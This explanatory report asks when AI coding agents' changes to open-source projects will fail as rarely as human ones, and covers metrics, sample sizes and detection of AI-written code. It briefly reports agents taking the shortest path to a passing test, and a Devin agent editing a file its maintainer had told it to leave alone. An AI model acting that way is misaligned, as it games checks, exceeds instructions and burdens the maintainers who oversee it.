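# Forecasting When AI-Written Code Will Be as Reliable as Human Code in Maintained Open-Source Projects

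## How open-source projects accept code, and how AI agents write it

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change under a public licence. Examples include the Linux kernel, most programming languages and many small libraries used in commercial products. In a maintained project, people called maintainers decide which changes to accept and are responsible for the result. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these changes, but a large share now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit its files, run commands and produce a finished change with little or no human typing. Forecasters want to know when those changes will fail as rarely as comparable human ones, a point called human parity.

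### One bug fix, from report to revert

pytest is a program that Python developers use to run their tests. Its code sits on GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, in a repository: a set of files together with the history of every change to them. Anyone can open an issue there, which is a public report of a bug or a request. On 14 December 2023 bbrown1867 (2023), in *Pytest aborts when fixture errors during teardown and --maxfail=1*, reported a crash. It happened when a test failed, the clean-up code that runs afterwards failed as well, and the user had told pytest to stop at the first failure. The clean-up error then never reached pytest's report file, which bbrown1867's team relied on to find faults.

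A maintainer who goes by bluetech found the cause within days. After each test, pytest cleans up only what the next test will not need. If the run stops early, the remaining clean-up falls to a last-resort routine, which could not handle errors. bluetech outlined two fixes and called one "a bit dangerous" because plugins (add-ons that other people write) might interfere with it. bbrown1867 tried that one, which took about one line of code, because it would get the error into the report file. bbrown1867 also admitted not understanding one of bluetech's warnings, probably for lack of context about the codebase.

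To propose a fix like this, a contributor copies the repository and starts a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main version. The contributor saves the edit there as one or more commits, each a recorded set of changes with an author and a message, and then opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to bring the branch into the project. This usually starts continuous integration, in which servers build the software with the change included and run the project's automated tests, often on several operating systems. If the build or a test fails, the contributor normally revises the change. Passing means the change broke nothing the tests cover, but the tests may leave much of the software unchecked.

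One maintainer approved the pull request, bbrown1867's *Fix teardown error reporting when --maxfail=1*, and asked whether to backport it, that is, copy it into the older 7.4 release line. bluetech pointed out that a second internal flag had the same defect, and asked for the check to be moved to a different function, where plugins would also see its effect. bluetech also wanted the flags to resist being switched off again, since the arrangement was "quite subtle" and a plugin that reset them would produce baffling failures. bluetech turned down the backport as too risky for a bug that had always been there. When bbrown1867 asked whether pytest could quietly ignore an attempt to reset a flag, bluetech replied that users would not understand why nothing had happened, and asked for a warning, with tests. bbrown1867 could not get one of those tests to work, so bluetech wrote it.

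The maintainers merged the branch into the main version, and the fix reached users in pytest 8.0.0. On 15 February 2024 Garrett-R (2024), in *Session-scoped fixture executed too many times with -x / --maxfails*, reported that shared set-up code now ran three times instead of two. The problem occurred in pytest-xdist, a separate plugin that spreads tests over several processes and handles early stops in its own way. A search through the commits identified the fix as the cause. bluetech did not know how to adapt the plugin, and on 23 February reverted the fix by adding a new commit that undid it. bbrown1867 then argued that the plugin had always mishandled early stops and that pytest 8 had only exposed the fault, and wrote a repair for the plugin. After that repair was released, the maintainers restored the fix on 2 May 2024, four and a half months after the original bug report.

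### Why a maintained project is a demanding place to write code

The test suite covered few of the considerations that decided what happened to that one line. No test required the check to be where plugins could see it, required a warning rather than silence, or forbade the backport. bluetech knew these things from years of maintaining the code, and newcomers, whether human or AI, learn them by having a change sent back.

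A second difficulty is that users come to depend on what a program happens to do, including behaviour nobody promised them. pytest-xdist had come to rely on the old clean-up order, so correcting that order, though reasonable, broke other people's test runs. Long-lived projects build up many such dependencies. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal windows, writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that nobody can keep in mind all of its historical invariants, the conditions that the rest of the code relies on, at once.

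Maintainers also have to handle bug reports for years after a merge, while the contributor can disappear the next day. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that many important codebases have one or two maintainers. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes a widening gap between the number of people who take part in projects and the number of maintainers who feel they own them. Code that works but is hard to understand therefore creates extra work that tests don't measure, and a maintainer may refuse it for that reason alone.

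Human contributors also make mistakes. bbrown1867 wrote the pytest fix with care and two maintainers looked at it, but it still caused problems when it was released. To be as reliable as human contributors, an agent has to make such mistakes no more often than they do, so much of the forecasting problem is finding out how often that is.

### What a coding agent does

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that lets the model act on a computer. A person describes the result they want in ordinary language. The program passes the request to the model, usually with a file of the project's standing instructions for agents, such as how to run the tests, which directories to leave alone and what style to follow. The model replies with an action, such as searching the code, opening a file, changing some lines or running a command. The program carries out the action and returns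 the output, which the model uses to choose its next action. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hours, until the tests pass or the agent reaches some other stopping point. The agent can then write the commit message and open the pull request itself. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, describes the agent as doing the first pass, which a human reviewer then accepts, adjusts or rejects.

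By late 2026, the products had grown more complex than a single model in a loop. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, launched that October, picks a model or mix of models for each step of a task, based on how much reasoning, code generation, debugging or tool use it needs. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, also reports that Copilot can run agent work on several repositories in parallel, and that one session can move between a cloud server, an editor and the command line. Agents also review code. Before reading each contribution line by line, de Icaza runs review tools from two competing companies on it. One of the tools starts several agents at once, each looking for a different type of mistake. He finds that the tools catch design flaws and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace.

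His account of the code that contributors' agents write is mixed. The early AI fixes he found in other people's copies of SwiftTerm patched symptoms and were not worth merging. Over the past year the fixes have mostly been "in the right ballpark", but he says many agents still take the shortest path to a passing test without considering the whole library. Although this is one maintainer's impression of one library, the habit he describes matters for projects like pytest. An agent given the December 2023 issue would have had bluetech's diagnosis to work from and could probably have produced the one-line fix in minutes. But pytest's own checks had already let the fault through once, and an agent that stopped when they passed would have let it through again.

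### Three routes into a project

Agent-written code can enter a project through a developer with write access, meaning permission to change the main version directly. The developer asks an agent for a change, may or may not review it, and commits it under their own name. Some tools credit the agent in the commit message, but others add nothing, so identifying AI-written code is a research problem of its own. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories and found almost no overlap between the agents visible in commits and those visible in pull requests. Agents that ran in the cloud and opened pull requests mostly added new features, while agents working inside a developer's editor or terminal mostly did maintenance. Studies of pull requests alone will therefore miss a good part of what agents do.

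Agent-written code also arrives in pull requests from the project's regular contributors, by the same steps as the pytest fix. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' pull requests after the merge, cites earlier work that describes a general shift from humans writing code with an agent's help to agents writing code that humans review. That review doesn't always happen. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks), and found that someone other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The sample is small, and practice varied sharply between agents. In repositories devoted to AI research and development, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found that AI pull requests were typically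 reviewed less often than others. That gap vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for much of it.

Open-source projects also receive unsolicited pull requests from strangers who have no write access. For decades, maintainers routinely answered complaints with "patches welcome", and de Icaza recalls that they mostly said it knowing that no patch would come. Now patches do come, and he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI in some way. He is grateful for them because each one documents a problem that a real user ran into, but he is much less grateful when contributors paste his review comments into a chatbot and paste the answer back.

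Projects have responded to the volume in different ways. GitHub now lets a project cap how many pull requests a person without write access may have open at once, which its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* presents as help for communities under strain. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites policies on AI tools published by the Linux kernel and the LLVM compiler project. Godot, a game engine, rejected a small fix from de Icaza because he had disclosed his AI workflow. He objects that rules about how someone wrote the code penalise honest contributors and keep good fixes in private copies, though he concedes that a project of Godot's size has reason to protect its volunteers' time. Because a project can refuse a pull request on policy alone, forecasters can't always treat a refusal as evidence of poor code.

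### How much of the code, and why the error rate matters

Amplifying found that 30% of pull requests on public GitHub in October 2026, across 32 programming languages, bore a visible trace of an AI agent. GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), gives the more widely circulated figure that over 40% of September pull requests began with an agent's first draft. The report's totals generally include private repositories, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes, so that figure does not describe open source alone. Both counts are minimums because they miss agents that leave no trace, and a share of pull requests is a poor guide to the share of lines. Agents were far less common in the established projects that much other software depends on. AI World found them credited as co-authors on 10% of pull requests to critical open-source repositories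 in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October, so the current figure is probably higher.

Volume alone does not tell anyone whether agents can work unattended. That depends on how often they err and what it costs to catch the errors, and a little arithmetic shows how the two trade off. Suppose a share *p* of an agent's changes are faulty, review takes *r* hours per change and catches a share *d* of the faults, and each fault that escapes costs *L* hours to trace and repair. Leaving aside the time it takes to fix what review catches, review saves *d* × *p* × *L* hours per change on average. Dropping it makes sense only when that saving is smaller than *r*, or in other words when

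*p* < *r* / (*d* × *L*).

If a review takes half an hour and catches half the faults, and each escaped fault takes ten hours to deal with (invented but plausible values), maintainers can skip reviewing an agent's changes when fewer than 10% of them are faulty. If an escaped fault takes a hundred hours, the limit drops to 1%. Better automated checks help by stopping faults before they reach a reviewer or a user. Review agents like de Icaza's shorten each human review, which makes review worth keeping even for a very reliable agent.

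The error rate at which agents can safely work unsupervised depends on the project, so any forecast about automating software engineering has to say which kind of project it means. The owner of a hobby program with a dozen users can merge an agent's code without reading it and tolerate occasional failures. Other people's tools are built on pytest, and it and a neighbouring project took more than four months to settle a problem with a single line that had passed every check.

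## Defining the event to be forecast

pytest's maintainers accepted bbrown1867's one-line fix, reverted it when a plugin broke, and later restored it. Whether the fix failed depends on the definition. A forecaster who counts reverts would record a failure. A forecaster who counts refusals by maintainers would record a success, and one who counts faults in the change itself would have to decide whether the fault lay in pytest or in the plugin. "AI-written code is as reliable as human code" is just as open. It covers several events that may arrive years apart, and by some definitions the event has already happened.

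AI-written code can be better than human code, equal to it or worse, depending on the measure. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code whose comments credited an AI tool with code from the same repositories that predated any sign of AI there. CodeQL, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were equal. Developers went back and edited the AI code more often than the human code within 30 and 90 days, but not within 7.

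### What counts as a failure

A change can fail by behaving wrongly, breaking something elsewhere in the software, or opening a security hole. These are the failures that matter to users, but they sometimes go unnoticed for years. Researchers therefore often count events that are easier to see, such as a maintainer rejecting the change, reverting it, or rewriting it soon after the merge.

Maintainers refuse changes for minor faults as well as serious ones. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had four maintainers from three Python projects, including pytest, review 296 AI-generated changes. The maintainers could refuse a change because it did not solve the problem, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. METR treats poor quality as the least serious of the three. A question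 about refusals is therefore partly about style, and agents could stop introducing bugs well before maintainers like the style of their code.

Reverts are easy to count and hard to dispute, but they miss every fault that a maintainer repairs without undoing the change. Counting later fixes catches more of those faults, but the count can also rise because developers are more active. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company that had ordered its developers to double their output. In the week after a pull request labelled as AI-written was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests that these developers were busier. Once the researchers allowed for this, the bug-fix gap was 0.3 points,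 which chance could easily produce.

The length of the time window also matters. The pytest fix was reverted more than a week after it was merged, so it would count as sound under a seven-day window but not under a 90-day one.

### Per change, per line or per feature

Human and AI changes differ in size, so which looks more reliable can depend on whether reverts are counted per commit or per line. In their census of agent traces, Khosravani and Mockus found that maintainers reverted 1.38% of commits by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and 1.03% of human commits in the same projects, which makes the agent's rate about a third higher. But in a sample of 41 agent commits and 58 human ones, the typical OpenHands commit added 52 lines and the typical human commit 28. Dividing the revert rates by these sizes gives roughly 0.27 reverts per thousand added lines for the agent and 0.37 for humans,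 so the agent's rate per line is more than a quarter lower.

This is a rough calculation from a small sample, and it uses medians where it should use averages. With averages the agent would look several times better still, because one of its commits added 143,802 lines. That is a good reason to distrust failure rates per line, since an agent can lower its rate by writing more lines. Mao and colleagues found that the AI commits in their data were smaller than the human ones, so AI changes are not always longer.

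Pull request size also explains much of the apparent difference between agents. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran a code-quality scanner on 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents. The scanner found an average of 8.3 new issues per pull request from Cursor and 0.5 from OpenAI's Codex. Per thousand changed lines, the agents did not differ significantly, although Cursor's typical figure stayed higher.

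Projects want working features and closed bug reports, so failures per unit of functionality would be the best measure. But functionality has no standard unit, and counting pull requests is a poor substitute if agents and people divide work differently. Suppose an agent delivers each feature as ten pull requests, each with a 1% chance of being reverted. About 10% of its features will then have some part reverted. If a human delivers each feature in one pull request with a 5% chance of being reverted, the human's revert rate is five times as high per pull request but about half as high per feature. A workable compromise is to count changes but compare only those from the same project, for the same kind of task and of similar size.

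### Which humans

"Human code" includes both a newcomer's first contribution and the work of someone who has maintained the project for ten years. One way to separate them, used in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026), is to score each developer by the share of a project's closed pull requests they wrote or reviewed, and call the top fifth core developers. Of the 1,701 developers in the study, all of whom had used agents, 390 were core and 1,311 were peripheral.

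The choice of human comparison group depends on the decision behind the forecast. A maintainer deciding whether to accept agents' unsolicited pull requests needs a comparison with first-time contributors, which is a low bar. A company deciding whether agents can take over its engineers' work needs a comparison with regular contributors or core developers. A pool of all human pull requests is weighted towards insiders. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the submitter and the person who merged the change were the same in 57.63% of merged human pull requests and 77.51% of merged agent ones. Facts about the submitter, including whether they also merged the change, accounted for 69% of the paper's statistical model's power to explain which human pull requests got merged and 76% for agent pull requests, far more than anything about the code.

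The most obvious comparison group, people who work without AI, is disappearing. In a separate experiment that METR (2026) described in February, developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

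A forecaster can instead compare agents with old human code, as Mao and colleagues did when they took their human samples from before each repository's first visible use of AI. This gives a fixed target, but projects' tests, reviewers and habits have changed since then. Comparing agents with current contributors avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because many of those contributors use AI without leaving a trace. Suppose agents' changes fail 3% of the time and unaided people's changes fail 2% of the time. If agents wrote half of the supposedly human changes, the human group's failure rate would be 2.5% and the gap would halve. Enough hidden AI use could make the two groups look equally reliable even if agents had not improved.

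### How much help the agent gets

METR warns that its comparison between agents and humans was not equal, because reviewers judged each agent on a single attempt, while the human contributors had usually revised their merged fixes in response to comments. Even so, the reviewers accepted only 68% of those human fixes in blind review, so a forecaster shouldn't define human performance as a 100% acceptance rate.

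If the forecast counts code that was revised during review, it partly measures the reviewer's work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a pull request by Devin, a commercial agent, to a Python project called instructor. The maintainer told the agent not to edit a certain file, but its next version still did, and the maintainer had to repeat the instruction before merging the result. If that change later proves sound, the maintainer deserves part of the credit. In another project, a developer took over an unfinished change from Codex, said that Codex had done a decent job but that the change needed many corrections, and later closed it unmerged.

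Records from live projects include agent-written code that received widely varying amounts of human supervision. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports no recorded review for 61.38% of 33,596 agent pull requests and visible human involvement in only 15.9%. Cynthia, Das and Roy found that developers accepted 74.1% of agents' changes without modifying them, and that peripheral developers were more likely than core developers to merge an agent's work without running automated checks.

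Review also filters out faulty changes, so an agent's merged changes can look as good as human ones even when its raw output is much worse. In an invented example, an agent gets 20 of 100 changes wrong and reviewers catch 18 of them, so 2 of the 82 merged changes are faulty, or 2.4%. People get 5 of 100 changes wrong and reviewers, who trust them more, catch half, which leaves 2.6% of the merged changes faulty. The error rates after review are similar, but before review the agent's is four times as high, and reviewing its changes takes far more work. A forecast about merged code is therefore weak evidence of whether agents could work without reviewers.

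### How many changes a test of parity needs

The forecaster also needs a rule for deciding when two failure rates count as the same. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because small studies often miss real differences. If maintainers revert 4 of 200 human changes and 6 of 200 agent changes, the difference won't be statistically significant on any standard test, though the agent's true rate may well be 50% higher.

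A non-inferiority test avoids this by making the agent prove its case. The forecaster first picks a margin, the largest shortfall that would make no practical difference. SAS, which makes statistical software, describes it as the amount by which a new treatment may differ from the standard one and still not count as inferior. The test then starts from the assumption that the agent is worse than humans by at least the margin, and declares parity only if the data make that assumption implausible. If the agent's true failure rate equals the human rate, the number of changes needed in each group is

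*n* = 2(*z_a* + *z_b*)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the failure rate and *d* the margin. The term *z_a* sets the risk of declaring parity wrongly. In a one-sided test at the 5% level it is 1.645, so an agent worse by exactly the margin passes one time in twenty. The term *z_b* sets the power, meaning the chance that an agent as good as humans passes the test, and is 0.842 for 80% power.

Take an invented human revert rate of 2% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, so that agents may be no worse than 2.5%. Then

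*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 9,700.

The test needs about 9,700 changes from agents and the same number from humans. If maintainers reverted 194 of the human changes (2%), the agents would pass with up to 209 reverts. UC Davis Health gives a medical example with an 82% success rate and a margin of ten percentage points, for which the same formula requires only about 183 patients per group. Showing parity in software takes a much larger sample because failures are rare and the margin is tight.

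The required sample size depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the margin to 0.25 points raises it to about 38,800 changes per group. If the agents' true rate is 2.2%, slightly worse than the human rate, it is still within the original 0.5-point margin, but the test needs about 28,000 changes per group to have an 80% chance of showing this. If one human change in a thousand introduces a security hole, a margin of a quarter of that rate requires nearly 200,000 changes per group, so agents could match humans on vulnerabilities long before anyone can demonstrate it.

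It also matters whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. A margin of half a percentage point lets agents fail a quarter more often than humans if the human revert rate is 2%, but more than twice as often if it is 0.4%. *Sample sizes for non-inferiority studies based on the difference between two proportions* (2020) warns medical researchers that margins expressed as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio lead to different sample sizes.

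The formula also assumes that changes are independent, but changes to the same project share reviewers, tests and habits. With 50 changes per project and a weak correlation of 0.01 between them, the required sample rises by about half, to about 14,400. To compare merged changes fairly, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* drew equal numbers of agent and human pull requests from each project in each period, which left 2,275 of each. If 2% of human changes are reverted, a sample of that size can rule out a revert rate of about 3% for agent changes.

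### What existing questions leave open

Forecasting platforms have hosted questions about coding agents for several years. The best documented is Grugett's *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us* on Manifold, where people bet play money. It asked whether an agent could "fairly reliably" turn a one-paragraph description into a pull request that Grugett would merge after a few comments, all within 30 minutes. It did not define "fairly reliably", how large a small feature could be, or what would happen if the merged code later failed.

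All of these gaps caused trouble. One trader asked whether it counted if he had to rewrite most of the code. Another declared an attempt a failure because a type error was still unfixed when the half hour ran out. The largest holder of YES shares worked at Manifold and planned to run a test himself, until another trader asked for a neutral judge. In July 2025 Grugett asked one agent to build one feature in his own company's product. It succeeded, and he resolved the question YES, although a single success is very little evidence of reliability. When a trader objected that the feature was closer to a snippet, Grugett agreed that the answer wasn't obvious and added that agents often wrote even small features more verbosely than an expert would.

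Questions based on benchmarks are easier to settle but measure something narrower. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports in which a fix succeeds if the project's tests pass. The background text treats a score of 95% as close to the performance of strong human engineers, but nobody checks whether a maintainer would accept the fixes. Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* specifies the conditions under which the AI works, but relies on the same kind of test. Another Manifold question uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, with the success rate set at 50%, so an agent could do very well on that measure and still fail half the tasks of that length.

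Other forecasting questions leave out reliability or depend on someone else's judgment of it. Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024), about "intern-level" machine-learning engineering, accepts draft code that "does not need to be bug free". Metaculus' *When will it be reported (in mainstream media) that Open AI thinks* (2024) is about agents that can "reliable execute tasks over several days", but it resolves on press reports of what OpenAI believes, and it had attracted one forecaster. None of these questions sets a human failure rate for the agent to match.

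Careful wording can settle the foreseeable cases in advance, but it cannot remove every ambiguity. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, quotes the rules of a market on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, would be out of power, and asks whether getting stuck in a lift and missing a key meeting would count.

### A complete question

The following question fixes each of the choices above.

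The question to be forecast is in which half-year coding agents will first match regular human contributors on reverts in established open-source projects. It covers 1,000 public GitHub repositories, each at least three years old and with at least 200 pull requests merged in 2026, on a list that the question's author publishes before forecasting opens. An agent change is a pull request that one of these projects merged during the half-year and that carries a visible trace of a coding agent in its account name, branch name, description or commit messages. It counts whether or not a person reviewed or edited it, but changes from accounts that only update dependencies do not count. Human changes are pull requests without such a trace, by people who already had at least ten merged pull requests in the same project. The resolver randomly draws equal numbers of agent and human changes from each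 project within each type of task (bug fix, new feature, other). A change fails if a later commit undoes all or part of it within 90 days of the merge, for any reason. A half-year qualifies if, both in it and in the following half-year, each group has at least 15,000 changes and the one-sided 95% upper limit on the agents' revert rate minus the human rate is below 0.5 percentage points. The question resolves to the first qualifying half-year, starting with January to June 2027, or to "2035 or later" if none before 2035 qualifies. The resolver collects the data from GitHub's public API at least 120 days after each half-year ends, and publishes the code and the counts.

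Requiring passes in two consecutive half-years makes it less likely that agents qualify by luck. An agent population that stayed exactly 0.5 points worse than humans would have a 5% chance of passing each test, and a 56% chance of passing at least once in the sixteen half-years up to the end of 2034. Its chance of passing twice in a row would be about 4%. The requirement also means the question can't resolve before late April 2028, however good the agents already are.

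Under these rules the pytest fix would count as a failure even though the maintainers later restored it. Asking the resolver to judge who was really at fault would invite the disputes that Grugett ran into, and the rule is equally strict for both groups. The half-point margin is worth reconsidering before the question is posted. Khosravani and Mockus measured human revert rates of 0.9% to 1.6%, and at a rate of 1% that margin would let agents fail 50% more often than people. A forecaster who wants to keep the allowed excess to a quarter of the human rate would need a margin of 0.25 points and about 19,600 changes per group, before any correction for changes that share a project.

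Small changes to the definition would move the date. Comparing AI with first-time contributors instead of regular ones would probably bring it forward. Using the human rate from the same projects in 2021 would stop hidden AI use from closing the gap, and could move the date either way, depending on whether AI has made human contributors more or less careful. Counting every change an agent submits, and treating a rejection for faulty code as a failure, would probably delay the date the most, because faulty changes that reviewers catch would then count against the agents.

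## Telling AI-written code from human-written code

Under the question proposed above, a pull request counts as an agent's if it carries a visible trace of one, and as a human's otherwise. Most comparisons in live projects sort changes in a similar way. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, does not record who or what typed the code. A trace is fairly good evidence that an agent took part, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that a person worked alone.

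### Four kinds of trace

The June 2026 census by Khosravani and Mockus is the broadest search for traces. It covers 180 million repositories from World of Code, an archive that gathers version histories from GitHub and other hosts, and compares snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers checked 495 matches by hand to see how often they were false.

Some agents, such as OpenHands and Devin, commit from their own bot accounts, each with a fixed name and email address. All 184 bot-account matches that the researchers checked were correct.

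Other agents sign the commit message. Replit, a service for building apps in a web browser, adds "Generated by Replit", and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a line crediting Claude as co-author. Searching for these signatures is more error-prone. In the hand check, 75% of matches from October 2025 and 90.5% of those from April 2026 were correct. The results also depend heavily on the exact search pattern. The first pattern for Replit found four commits in the October 2025 snapshot, only one of them genuine, and the corrected pattern found 312,705.

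A few tools add a suffix to the author's name. Aider, an open-source command-line tool, adds "(aider)" to the developer's name. In the December 2024 snapshot, this suffix identified 355 developers and 25,215 commits, although only four projects contained an Aider configuration file. Between 79% and 87% of the name matches were correct, and the false matches included people named Claude.

Finally, some agents leave only a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md or copilot-instructions.md, which tells the agent how to behave in that project. GitHub Copilot's file appeared in 92,276 projects in December 2024, while fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any sign of Copilot. A configuration file shows that somebody set the agent up, but not which changes the agent wrote. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in April 2026, 63.6% had at least one commit signed by Claude. The others may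 use Claude without signing its commits, or may have stopped using it.

The number of AI-written commits a study finds depends heavily on which traces it looks for. Khosravani and Mockus combined bot accounts with message signatures and found 850,157 Claude Code commits in the October 2025 snapshot, which is a minimum. Bot accounts alone gave 28,154, or 3.3%, because Claude Code usually commits under the developer's own name. A study that recognised agents only by their accounts would therefore have counted about 97% of the known Claude Code commits as human-written.

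### Pull requests and commits show different agents

The census found that the agents visible in commits are almost entirely different from those visible in pull requests. This comes from a comparison with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 that many studies of coding agents use.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census, October 2025 snapshot |
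|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The commit search and AIDev cover different periods, but their results still differ when the periods are matched. During the period AIDev covers, the commit search found 7,102 repositories using Claude Code, while AIDev found 1,915. A census of pull requests would have missed 79% of the repositories that the commit search found. For Codex, the commit search found 37 of the 84,704 repositories that AIDev had identified.

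Part of the explanation is squash merging, in which maintainers replace all the commits in a pull request with a single new one, often losing the agent's signature. Codex's work mostly arrives this way. Claude Code had the opposite problem, because pull requests were not part of its workflow until late September 2025, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026).

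This matters for reliability because each dataset's human group can contain agent-written code that can be identified only in the other dataset. A squashed Codex change looks like a human commit, and a developer's pull request full of unsigned Claude Code work looks like a human pull request. Even a single agent does different kinds of work in pull requests and commits. Features made up 45% of Devin's classifiable pull requests and 21% of its classifiable commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A failure rate measured on one may therefore not hold for the other.

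Branch names help identify pull requests written by agents, since many agents start their branch names with their own name, but this evidence is stronger for some agents than for others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found independent confirmation of an agent's work on 95% of branches beginning "codex/" but only 42% of those beginning "claude/". The question in the previous section accepts a branch name as a trace, so its resolver should check a sample by hand.

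### How traces disappear

Developers can usually switch signatures off. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text, that Cursor lets them remove it, and that the default for crediting Copilot in Microsoft's code editor changed in three consecutive releases. A jump in an agent's apparent activity can therefore come from a settings change. Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that tell the agent never to sign commits. In their adoption study, more than 40% of the projects that showed signs of agent use had no such signs in their commits.

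*Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub repositories had adopted agents by February 2026. According to the study, this estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, partly because a project that had given up on agents would be unlikely to keep updating the agents' instructions.

It can be impossible to settle whether a particular contribution was written by AI. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits carried no AI signature, so a dataset that relies on such traces would count them as human-written.

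### Judging authorship by style

Researchers have also trained classifiers to recognise AI code from the text itself. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) started from Python functions that people had certainly written, many of them from 2018. One language model described each function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description, which gave matched human and AI examples. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.964, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen AI example higher than a randomly chosen human one about 96% of the time. They first estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of new Python functions by US developers in December 2024, and the version published in *Science* (2026) gives 29%.

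Classifiers do best on code that resembles their training examples. The lead model in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) misclassified 601 of the 100,000 samples in its validation set. In *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026), one model had an error rate of 38% on JavaScript, a language it had not been trained on.

Files that mix human and AI code are harder still to classify, and agents produce them when they edit an existing project. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, set their detector to flag no more than 1% of human files. At that setting it caught an average of 48% of the files that AI had written or changed, across six kinds of AI involvement, and did much worse where a model had only filled gaps in human code. It raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. But when the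 researchers used it to mark individual lines in those files, it wrongly flagged 17% of them.

Horikawa and colleagues ran the test closest to a forecaster's needs. They took commits from 1,226 established repositories, removed the signatures from those that agents had signed, and tried to identify those commits again. The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, but agents had signed only 5.9% of the commits. In every 1,000 commits, the detector would flag about 29 of the 59 signed by agents and about 59 that counted as human, so only a third of its flags would be right. Some of the flagged commits that counted as human may have been unsigned agent work, but there is no way to tell from the data.

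Most of the signal that distinguished AI-written commits from human ones came from the commit message. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages were 73 words long and people's were 10. When Claude Code commits were compared with human ones of similar size from the same project, language and month, a detector that saw only the code had an AUC of 0.533. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) also found that pull-request descriptions and commit messages identified agents far better than their code did. A developer who rewrites the message therefore removes most of the evidence. Detectors also become outdated. The best one fell to an AUC of 0.524 on Claude Code when its training data contained no Claude Code commits, and human messages have grown longer since 2020.

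### How much AI code the human group contains

Ghaleb checked the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human and found that 334 of them (5.0%) openly credited an AI tool. A classifier that could not see those credits rated 10.5% as more likely AI than human. Ghaleb treats 10.5% as an upper bound, but the bound is hardly firm because the classifier was trained on the doubtful labels. The figures are also old, and AI use has grown since. Amplifying found traces of agents in 30% of public pull requests. If agents wrote another 20% without leaving a trace, they would have written 29% (20 of 70) of the pull requests that appear human.

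A classifier too weak to sort single changes can still help to estimate this share, provided its error rates are known. Daniotti and colleagues use the correction

*c* = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

where *c* is the true share of AI code in a group, *d* the share that the classifier flags, *t* the share of AI code it catches and *f* the share of human code it wrongly flags. Suppose a classifier catches 50% of AI changes, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 14% of the apparent human group. Then *c* is 0.09 / 0.45, or 20%. The answer is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of human changes, perhaps because people now write longer messages, *c* is only 10%.

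### What this does to a comparison

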